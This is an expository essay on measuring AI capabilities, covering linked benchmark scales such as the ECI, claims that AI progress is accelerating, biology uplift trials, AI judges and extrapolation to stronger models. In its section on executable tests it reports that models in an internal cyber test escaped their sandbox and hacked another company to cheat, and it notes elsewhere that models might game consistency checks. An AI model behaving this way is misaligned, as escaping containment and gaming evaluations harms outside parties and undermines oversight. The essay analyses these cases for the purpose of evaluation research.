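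An error in the size of the unit is more serious. In the table, the models' standard deviation is 0.95 on the old test and 0.86 on the new one. The difference may be chance, or one unit on the new test may be worth 1.1 units on the old, which would put the stronger model at 5.3 instead of 5.0. Three models are too few to tell which, and the error matters most for models far above those used to make the link. Errors in the unit also multiply along the chain. If each link is off by 10% in the same direction, one unit on the fourth test converts to 1.1³, or 1.33, units on the first.

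### What school tests show about long chains

Education researchers have built scales like this since the 1920s. Vertical scaling puts the tests for successive school years on one scale, so that a school can follow a pupil's growth from, say, age seven to age 14. Seven-year-olds never see the questions for 14-year-olds, so any comparison between the two groups depends on all the tests in between.

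The pattern of growth a scale shows depends heavily on the method used to build it. Scales built with L. L. Thurstone's method, which assumes that ability within each school year follows a bell curve, have tended to show pupils spreading further apart as they get older, while scales built with item response theory have often shown the spread shrinking. Gregory Lewis, whose objection to time horizons also applies here, calls the whole exercise "nightmarish" because the choice of method can make children's progress seem to speed up or stall, and there is little evidence to show which method is right.

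A small error in each link can make steady growth appear to slow. Suppose pupils gain 10 points of real ability every year, but each link between one year's test and the next reduces measured gains by a further 10%. Measured gains will then be 10, 9 and 8.1 points in the first three years and only 4.8 in the eighth. Someone who trusted these figures would conclude that pupils in the eighth year learn about half as fast as those in the first, and might blame their teachers.

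The material tested also changes as the tests get harder. School mathematics is mostly arithmetic for young children and later becomes algebra. Items suitable for two neighbouring years tend to cover material common to both, so a link based on them can miss much of what the older pupils have just learned. AI benchmarks have changed similarly, from commonsense and general-knowledge questions to programming and competition mathematics.

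### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models. They treat each benchmark as a single item, and predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of model and benchmark. They dropped models tested on three benchmarks or fewer, then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to all the scores at once. The links therefore form a web, where a model with ten scores ties ten benchmarks together, and one bad link does less harm than it would in a chain.

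As with any scale from item response theory, the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, the commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Using another benchmark instead made little difference to the results.

The research group Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two anchors fix the zero and the size of the unit, as the melting and boiling points of water do for Celsius. The anchors' scores have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval around any other model's score shows the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

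Slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI is better at separating two similar models. WeirdML is more useful for linking tests, because models of very different strength can all score well away from 0% and 100% on it.

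Ho and colleagues cross-validated the method by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The curve accounted for 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. They also fitted a conversion from capability to METR's time horizon on a random 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the other 40%. It accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for 75% on their own.

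These are good results for interpolation, since a random split usually leaves both weaker and stronger models in the data than the hidden one. The closest thing to a test on stronger models was a forecast that used only results up to September 2024. It slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because developers had started training models to reason at length before answering.

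The method also gives each model only one number. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models showed the reverse pattern. If most of the models used to link an older general benchmark to a new coding benchmark are Claude models, the coding benchmark will look easier than it is for other models.

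Training models to do well on particular benchmarks could also bias the links between tests. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks whose scores developers advertise with benchmarks they ignore. Models' estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the rate they measured, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### When the strongest model has outgrown the older tests

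Epoch AI includes a model in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%. A model that scores above 90% on the old benchmarks and within that range on only three new ones therefore has no ECI score.

A fourth such score gives the model an ECI, but that ECI depends on the difficulty of the new benchmarks, which is estimated from older models that mostly failed them. Ho and colleagues think this led them to overestimate the difficulty of their hardest benchmarks. Suppose models with an ECI of 150 score 3% on a new benchmark that is as steep as ARC-AGI (a slope of 0.21). Its difficulty is then 150 + ln(0.97/0.03)/0.21, or about 167. If they score 1%, it is about 172. Lucky guesses or a faulty grader can easily account for those two percentage points, yet they change the estimated ECI of any stronger model that scores 50% by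 five points. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. If the benchmark were as shallow as WeirdML, the difference would be 14 points.

In the worst case, no model has an informative score on both the old and the new benchmarks. Adding 20 points to the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark in the newer group would then change no predictions, so the estimated distance between the groups would depend entirely on the statistician's starting assumptions. Epoch AI's assumptions are deliberately vague, so the uncertainty intervals for the new models should become very wide. Preventing this problem is much easier than repairing it, but it requires running several older models on the new tests while those models are still available, and keeping some tests of intermediate difficulty in use.

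A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* suggested testing how well the index will cope with saturation by extending it back through benchmarks that are already saturated. Ho and colleagues' main analysis starts in 2023, but they also tried a version that goes back to 2019. Progress came out slower, at 0.42 units a year instead of 0.55. The step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1 unit, although many users had found the earlier step more impressive. The users may be wrong, but the sparse older data or uneven units on the scale could also explain the mismatch.

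METR now has its own index, MCI. Kinniment and colleagues describe the modelling method in an appendix to their November 2026 update, which also reports time horizons on longer tasks. The more tasks MCI and the time horizons share, the less support they give each other, because a flaw in a shared task would affect both.

### Scales based on what a task demands

The ECI measures difficulty by which models fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) instead measures what a task demands, using 18 scales for different kinds of demand, such as how much specialist knowledge the task needs. Each scale has no upper limit and comes with a written rubric that people can understand and apply to any test question. Because the rubrics set the levels, a question's level does not change when a stronger model arrives.

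The researchers then used the demand levels to build an "assessor", a program that predicts whether a model will get a particular question right. They report that it predicts very well on new tasks and benchmarks as well as on familiar ones. Predicting a known model's results on new tasks is a harder test than predicting scores hidden at random, but it is a different problem from predicting the results of a much stronger model.

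These scales still work when a model solves every older item, because a question can have a level even if nobody has ever answered it. But someone has to use the rubrics to tell a very demanding task from an even more demanding one, perhaps when no human can do either. The assessor has learned how success falls with demand only at the levels that existing models and questions cover, so its predictions for higher levels are reliable only if the same pattern continues. Careful wording of the rubrics also can't guarantee that the step between two low levels is as big as the step between two high ones.

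### The equal-interval objection

Lewis claims that no measure of AI ability has equal units, which would include the ECI. Epoch AI takes the opposite view, saying that in theory a rise in its index from 100 to 110 is as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend means faster progress.

In one sense this is true by construction. If the curve is right, a 10-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies the ratio of a model's successes to its failures on ARC-AGI by about 8. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the choice of curve, not from observations of models. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%, and it fitted as well as the logistic curve, explaining 87% of the variance against the logistic curve's 86%. The two curves imply different distances between the same scores. In this table, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit on both.

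| Rise in score | Units with the logistic curve | Units with the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% to 88% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 95% to 99% | 1.7 | 0.2 |

Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because a different curve would change the fine detail but leave the broad picture much the same. Even replacing ECI scores with the models' rank order gives a similar chart, since the two correlate at about 0.97. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If each new benchmark spreads its scores over a narrower range of ability than the last, scores could keep climbing at the same pace even while real progress slows. Distinguishing this from steady progress requires the equation's assumption that every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of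 the models but not the distances between them.

Lewis has some evidence that this matters. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or twice as steep without a setting that pulls the estimates together. Many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the reasoning models of that period were especially good at. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, and Lewis suggests that part of the speed-up could come from a change in what the index was measuring.

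Lewis's last step applies even to a perfect scale of test performance. Chess ratings have a real unit, because a given difference in rating always means the same odds of winning, and one can rate models on a benchmark the same way. But a model that beats another at coding problems 999 times in 1,000 is not a thousand times better at coding. Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719. If minutes were units of ability, this update would be a bigger advance than everything in AI before it, which Lewis finds absurd.

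### What is left of claims about acceleration

In its strongest form, the objection implies that the claim "AI progress is accelerating" is neither true nor false until someone names a scale. If every five ECI points double the time horizon, models at 140, 150 and 160 have horizons in the ratio 1 : 4 : 16. The two steps are equal in ECI points, but the second is four times as large as the first in hours.

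Some measures of speed stay the same however the scale is stretched. For example, the number of months a company needs to match a rival's model depends only on which model is better. Comparing developers can also help show whether a bend in a trend comes from the scale or from faster progress. If the scale is stretched at a certain level of ability, each developer's trend should bend when its models reach that level. If one company has really sped up, its trend should bend at a certain date, and a rival passing through the same levels need not show the same bend.

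The best-known recent claim of this kind concerns Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, as its main public measure. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, so the estimate depends more on the method than on the scatter in the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7.

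When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unequal units could explain some of the increase but probably not all of it. If the unit were off by 10% at every link, always in the same direction, steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 1.4 after three or four links and 1.9 after about seven. METR also relied on evidence other than AECI, though it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative.

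Even with equal units, changes in the rate of improvement are hard to detect. When Ho and colleagues applied their detection method to scores from simulated models that improved at a constant rate, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

### Agreement between measures, and outside yardsticks

One reply to Lewis is that several measures show acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. On the first three, progress was faster than a single straight line would predict, and the best fit was one trend for models without reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

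The four measures are not independent, which weakens the three-out-of-four result. The mathematics index uses several benchmarks that also feed the ECI. Lewis argues that METR's task suite has the same fault as the ECI, since it combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. The trend bends upwards at a score of about 25%, where the short tasks run out. WeirdML is a single benchmark rather than a combination, which fits his explanation. Epoch AI's explanation is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on working like that. There is also only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so a bend would be hard to see. The evidence is not enough to choose between these explanations.

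A second reply is to tie the scale to something outside AI. Nguyen and Fithian regard this as the key idea behind METR's chart, and compare it to the Lexile Framework, which turns reading ability into an externally interpretable measure. They fairly contrast it with the ECI, which can combine many more benchmarks because it has no such tie, but whose numbers are harder to interpret. METR ties its scale to human working time, but equal multiples of that time are not equal steps in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows.

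Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure. The amount customers will pay for a better model shows what the improvement is worth to them, though not how much more capable the model is, and people already know why wages and unemployment matter. But economic figures also reflect how quickly companies adopt a product and how hard its makers compete, so they track capability only loosely and after a delay. They are also of little use for questions about biological weapons.

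### Where the comparison with temperature breaks down

Early thermometry also had an equal-interval problem. Neither mercury nor alcohol expands perfectly evenly as it warms, and each is uneven in a different way. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer marked to agree at two fixed points will therefore disagree in between, and no one can tell from the readings alone which liquid expands more evenly. But these disagreements were small compared with those between AI measures, where one can rise in a straight line while another doubles every few months.

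In the nineteenth century, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature through the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives out. This definition does not depend on any particular liquid, so a degree means the same thing whichever thermometer is used. Lewis wonders whether the fairly regular relation between computing power and a language model's prediction error might one day lead to something similar for AI, but no current theory provides it. Overlap between tests, which Chang requires of any extended scale, can show that two benchmarks rank models consistently, but it cannot show that their units are equal.

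Some safety decisions need only a ranking of models. If a developer has established by other means that a certain model can do something dangerous, any model that ranks above it on that particular skill has also passed the threshold, even if the scale distorts the distances between models. But a safety margin, such as a rule to start preparing when models come within five points of the threshold, depends on how much ability five points represent. This is what the index measures worst near the top of the scale, where few models link the tests.

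## What scores are checked against: experts, AI judges and real outcomes

A common scale can rank models, but learning what a score means in practice requires comparing it with a reference outside the test. For AI evaluations, that reference is usually a group of human experts. This worked well while the experts were clearly better than the models, but on many tests they no longer are.

### The four-to-one rule

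Calibration laboratories commonly look for a reference whose uncertainty is at most a quarter of that of the instrument they are checking. If a thermometer has an uncertainty of 1 °C and the reference thermometer 0.25 °C, the comparison has an uncertainty of √(1² + 0.25²), or 1.03 °C. The reference adds only 3%, which the laboratory can ignore. If the reference also had an uncertainty of 1 °C, the comparison's uncertainty would be 1.41 °C, and when the two disagreed nobody could tell which was wrong. If the reference's uncertainty were 2 °C, most of any disagreement would come from the reference.

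The rule that a standard should be four times as accurate as the instrument it calibrates is a conventional compromise between accuracy and cost. It applies to every link of a traceability chain, so a chain of three calibrations has to start from a standard about 64 times as accurate as the instrument at the end.

### A biology test, link by link

Safety researchers care about a model's score on virology questions because a high score might mean the model could help someone cause an epidemic. At least four links connect the score to the harm.

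| Link | What researchers measured | On which models | For stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a test score to expert level | 61% correct, against 21.6% for experts | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Easy to repeat, but the experts are already far behind |
| From expert-level answers to a novice's written plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan | A frontier model of 2025 or earlier | Needs a new study |
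| From a written plan to laboratory work | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | Models of mid-2025 | Needs a new trial |
| From laboratory work to harm | Nothing | None | Unknown |

The first row comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment of OpenAI's model, found that a version with its biology filters off got about 61% of the questions it answered right. This version did equally well on a revised test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain its lead over the experts.

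The size of the lead depends on which experts took the test and how. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a human baseline of 40% for a set of 350 virology questions that also came from SecureBio. A model that scored 30% would beat the earlier expert baseline but fall short of this one. OpenAI also tested 19 scientists with doctorates on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Their median score was 42%, while their consensus scored 54%. Pooling experts therefore gives a stronger reference, but a 12-point gain would not close the gap with a model that scores nearly three times the baseline.

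*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the group with the model would have.

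Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices in a laboratory. Their research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the techniques. Everyone got four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet with language models blocked. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff assessed their samples without knowing which group they came from.

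The main outcome was whether people finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so. Experts and practised forecasters had overestimated both groups, predicting that 27% would succeed with AI and 12% without it.

This result is only weak evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people finished. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

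Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated the gain on a typical task at a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

### Why the test and the trial disagree

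One of the models in the trial was OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the trial writing for METR (2026). Yet the laboratory benefit in the trial was somewhere between none and a factor of about 2.6. A model's VCT score is therefore not enough to predict its uplift, the improvement it makes to a person's results.

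The VCT measures what a model knows when an expert has written the question, while the trial measures what a beginner achieves with the model's help. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask, or may miss wrong answers. The beginners may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to show than to describe.

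The trial supplies only one point on the curve relating test scores to laboratory results, which isn't enough to predict how much a newer model with a higher score would improve those results. That depends on what was holding participants back in 2025. When they asked for help with assembling DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and a later model may not make those mistakes. If the main obstacle was handling the cells, improved written answers would help much less. Novices may also have become better at using AI since then.

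The co-author's post for METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check the benchmark tests that developers run on each model in between. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, but according to the post, LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost more, at $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so testing another model adds little to the total. If a repeat gave one group the mid-2025 models again, researchers could separate the effect of better models from that of different participants. Showing whether the curve bends would take at least three trials, on models of different strength.

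Nobody has measured the last link, from laboratory work to harm, and the experiment would be unethical. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a fully equipped laboratory and didn't ask them to buy materials or combine the steps into one project. A novice who finished the tasks would still be far from able to cause an epidemic. But as CSIS points out, the remaining obstacles depend on who is trying. A well-equipped team already has the skills that the novices lacked, so the trial is poor evidence of what AI would add to that team's work.

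Certainty decreases with each step from the score towards the final reference, whereas in calibrating a measuring instrument it increases. A score on a few hundred questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, the main result of the trial is uncertain by a factor of three in each direction, and the final step has no figure at all.

### Experts who disagree with one another

Unlike virology questions, research plans have no answer key, so a judge's opinion becomes the reference. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

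Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After them, agreement rose to 68%, counting only judgements made with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs where one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other experts agree with the label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time.

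On 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5's score was only just distinguishable from chance. It reached that score only at its highest reasoning effort, and got 48% at the lowest. The other models Baig and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all scored within the range expected from guessing.

The models cause part of the problem. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. When Baig and colleagues hid that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

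The expert labels contain errors, and the rate at which experts agree gives an idea of how many. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each expert independently picks it with probability r. Two experts then agree with probability r² + (1 − r)², so their 77% agreement rate implies that r is about 0.87. A judge that was always right would match the labels 87% of the time, while a model that had learned to copy the labellers' mistakes could score 100%. The always-right judge would probably score somewhat above 87% in practice, because Baig and colleagues filtered the labels for confidence, but a judge better than the experts would still lose marks for correct answers that differ from the labels.

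A majority vote of five such experts would reduce the error from 13% to about 2% if their mistakes were independent. People in the same field share assumptions, so the real improvement would be smaller. About a fifth of the disagreements came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. More careful reading cannot resolve those, because the researchers had not agreed on what they were measuring.

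Other evidence supports using AI judges. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compares them with two human experts on 50 research proposals from nine AI systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best AI judges correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The paper concludes that AI judges are a reasonable substitute for experts. But the comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because averaging two experts' scores removes some of the noise. A third expert whose scores correlated with each of the others' at 0.56 would correlate with their average at 0.63. The proposals also came from nine systems, so they may have differed more in quality, and been easier to tell apart, than TASTE's proposals, which all came from one.

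Human graders are a much better reference when they grade attempts at their own job. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff, who design evaluations, scored evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Such graders can be confident in their verdict while the work is clearly worse than their own, but the method will stop working well once models regularly match them.

For some tasks, it is unclear what it would mean for a model to be better than its graders. Philosophy has no answer key, so a test of how well models score philosophical arguments has to use somebody's judgement as the standard. METR had models score such arguments, and the models did worse than people. If a future model disagrees with the standard, its score alone won't show whether it misjudged an argument or saw a flaw that people missed.

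### Correcting an AI judge

Experts are slow and expensive, so testers often have a language model grade the answers and ask people to mark only a sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, analyses how to correct the judge's errors from such a sample. Let θ be the true share of correct answers, q₁ the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. The share of answers that the judge accepts is then

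p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

Evaluators can correct a score for the judge's known error rates with the formula epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If it accepts 62% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 60%.

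The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies errors. With a J of 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the judge's acceptance rate moves the corrected score by ten points.

Testers who reuse q₁ and q₀ from an older model assume that the judge makes the same mistakes on a stronger model's answers. A stronger model might write more convincing wrong answers, or reach right answers through reasoning that the judge doesn't follow. The table applies the same correction to three invented models.

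| Model | True score | Judge accepts right answers | Judge accepts wrong answers | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one that testers labelled | 60% | 90% | 20% | 62% | 60% |
| Stronger, with convincing mistakes | 70% | 90% | 50% | 78% | 83% |
| Stronger, with unfamiliar right answers | 80% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 46% |

In both cases the correction makes the result worse, and the best model comes last. Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, one judge had a J of 0.18 for one small model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Fiedler reports that a comparison using the same error rates for two models confidently ranked the worse one higher. On mathematics questions, the same judge had nearly equal values, 0.64 and 0.67. The problem therefore depends on the subject as well as the judge, and testers can find it only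 by labelling answers from every model they compare.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses a fresh sample of the new model's own answers. In its simplest form, the corrected score is the human score on the sample, plus the judge's score on all the answers, minus the judge's score on the sample. If people accept 55% of the sample, and the judge accepts 65% of the sample and 70% of all the answers, the estimate is 55 + 70 − 65, or 60%. A refined version multiplies the difference between the judge's two scores by a weight, which shrinks when the judge is poor and leaves only the human score if it reaches zero.

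Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns that a judge's high agreement with people is not a reason to skip the correction. For many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise, so across thousands of answers even a small bias, such as a preference for longer ones, looks statistically significant.

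Prediction-powered inference still needs experts to mark a random sample of answers. If they mark only the answers they find easy to understand, the correction will be wrong for the rest, and on a test of a very strong model those may be the answers that matter. The experts' marks also have to be right. If they reject a correct proof because they can't follow it, the correction will shift the AI judge's scores towards their mistake.

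The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for freelance work such as architectural design. The judge opens the files in real applications, as a client would, and decides whether a client would accept them. In one case, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and had no textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would have overrated the work. The center calibrated its AI judge on earlier models and concluded that human judges are still necessary.

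Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, a majority vote accepts only 2.8%. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote still accepts 10%, and the judges always agree, which makes them look more reliable. Models trained on similar text may well share misconceptions with one another and with the model under test. A judge may also favour answers from its own model family. *IdeaScientist* measures this favouritism and finds it negligible in one judge, but it can't use agreement among the judges to detect an error they all share.

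### References that do not need a better expert

The temperature scale is based on events such as the freezing of silver, which anyone with the right equipment can recognise. The best candidates for testing superhuman models are tasks where success is hard to achieve but similarly easy to confirm.

Machine-checked proofs come closest to a standard that stays valid however strong the model is. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step in the same way, whether a student or a superhuman model wrote the proof. Scores can be checked against such proofs in mathematics and in writing software that has to meet a formal specification. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. The checker also doesn't assess whether a theorem is interesting, so it can't be used to score a model's choice of what to prove.

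Executable tests can be used more widely. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the designers had planted no route for an attacker. Both models found one and solved the exercise. Marking the attack didn't require a reference solution or a panel of hackers, because it was enough to check whether the attacker got in. A failure would have been harder to interpret, since there might have been no way in. SecureBio's ReproBAIT has an AI agent rebuild published biological AI tools, then compares the performance of the agent's version with that of the original. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 78% and 107% on its tasks, so scores can exceed the level reached by the people who built the originals.

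These tests can provide a reference for scores in programming, hacking and machine-learning engineering, but only for the properties that the program checks. Stronger models may also compromise the reference itself. CSIS describes an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test, disclosed in July 2026, in which the company's models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in was still good evidence of the models' hacking ability, and better evidence than the score they were trying to raise.

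When nobody can check whether a model's answer is correct, testers can look for contradictions among its answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports that a leading chess engine gave opposite verdicts on equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records would get worse over time. If a model gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 40% chance of not happening, the total is 110% instead of 100%, so even a tester who doesn't know the true probability can tell that at least one figure is wrong by five points or more.

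Consistency checks can show the minimum error a model makes in forecasting, games or legal judgement. They can't show ability, because a model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question is consistent but useless. A model can also be consistently wrong, and one that recognises the check might make its answers agree without improving them.

Real-world outcomes are the most convincing reference and usually the slowest. Scores can be checked against them in forecasting, once the events have happened, and in experimental science. In one project that CSIS describes, researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of them and recovered 16 that worked. No expert had to judge whether the designs were plausible. But the researchers filtered the candidates and carried out the laboratory work, so the result measures what they and the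 AI achieved together.

Researchers could in principle check scores for research judgement against real outcomes too, by carrying out both of the TASTE proposals being compared instead of asking experts which they prefer. The human-written proposals on which Baig and colleagues modelled theirs were meant to take one or two people four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. If the 50 proposals in the benchmark are of similar size, completing them all would take 17 to 33 years of researchers' time and up to $3 million of computing. People would still have to decide which results were important.

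## Predicting a stronger model's results from weaker models

Real outcomes can take years to arrive, and developers often want to know what a model will be able to do before they train it. Some people answer that evaluations "scale", which can mean any of three independent claims: researchers can forecast a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models, test writers can make harder tests as fast as models improve, or AI can take over the evaluators' work.

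### How far a fitted line can reach

The simplest forecast fits a straight line to the scores of n models, plotted against some quantity x, such as release date or the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The variance of the error in predicting a new model's score at x is

s²[1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx]

where s is the typical scatter of the scores around the line, x̄ is the average of the x values and Sxx is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The 1 stands for the new model's own scatter and 1/n for the uncertainty in the height of the line. The last term comes from the uncertainty in the slope, and it grows with distance from the data.

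For five models at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, x̄ is 3 and Sxx is 10. The bracket is 1.2 at x = 3 and 1 + 0.2 + 25/10 = 3.7 at x = 8. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it rises from 1.10s to 1.92s. If the true relationship is linear, a forecast three units beyond the strongest model has less than twice the standard error of one in the middle of the data.

Suppose the five models scored 19.5, 26, 30, 34 and 40.5%. The best-fitting line rises by five percentage points per unit of x, with a scatter of 0.9 points, and predicts 55% at x = 8. The 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain the new model's score 95% of the time, is 55 ± 5.6. Five models are too few to estimate the scatter precisely, so the multiplier on the standard error is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96. We can now compare two gentle curves, 30 + 5(x − 3) ± ½[(x − 3)² − 2].

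| x | Actual score | Curve bending upwards | Curve bending downwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 21 | 19 |
| 2 | 26 | 24.5 | 25.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 | 31 |
| 4 | 34 | 34.5 | 35.5 |
| 5 | 40.5 | 41 | 39 |
| 8 | ? | 66.5 | 43.5 |

Both curves come within 1.5 points of all five scores. Even on a test of 2,500 questions, chance moves a score of 30% by about a point, so these scores aren't enough to rule out either curve. At x = 8 the curves are 23 points apart, and both lie outside the line's 95% interval.

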